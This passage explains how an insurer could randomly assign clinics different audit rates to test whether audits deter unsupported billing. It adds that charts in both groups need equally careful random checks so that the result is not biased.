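An insurer could measure these effects directly. Manheim suggests randomly assigning different measures to different groups and comparing the results, and the same design would work for audit rates, fines or billing units. If clinics with a 5 per cent chance of an audit billed fewer unsupported codes than similar clinics with a 1 per cent chance, the insurer would have evidence that audits deter such billing as well as detect it. It would need to check a random sample of charts in both groups with equal care, because the extra audits would otherwise find more errors even if billing had not changed.
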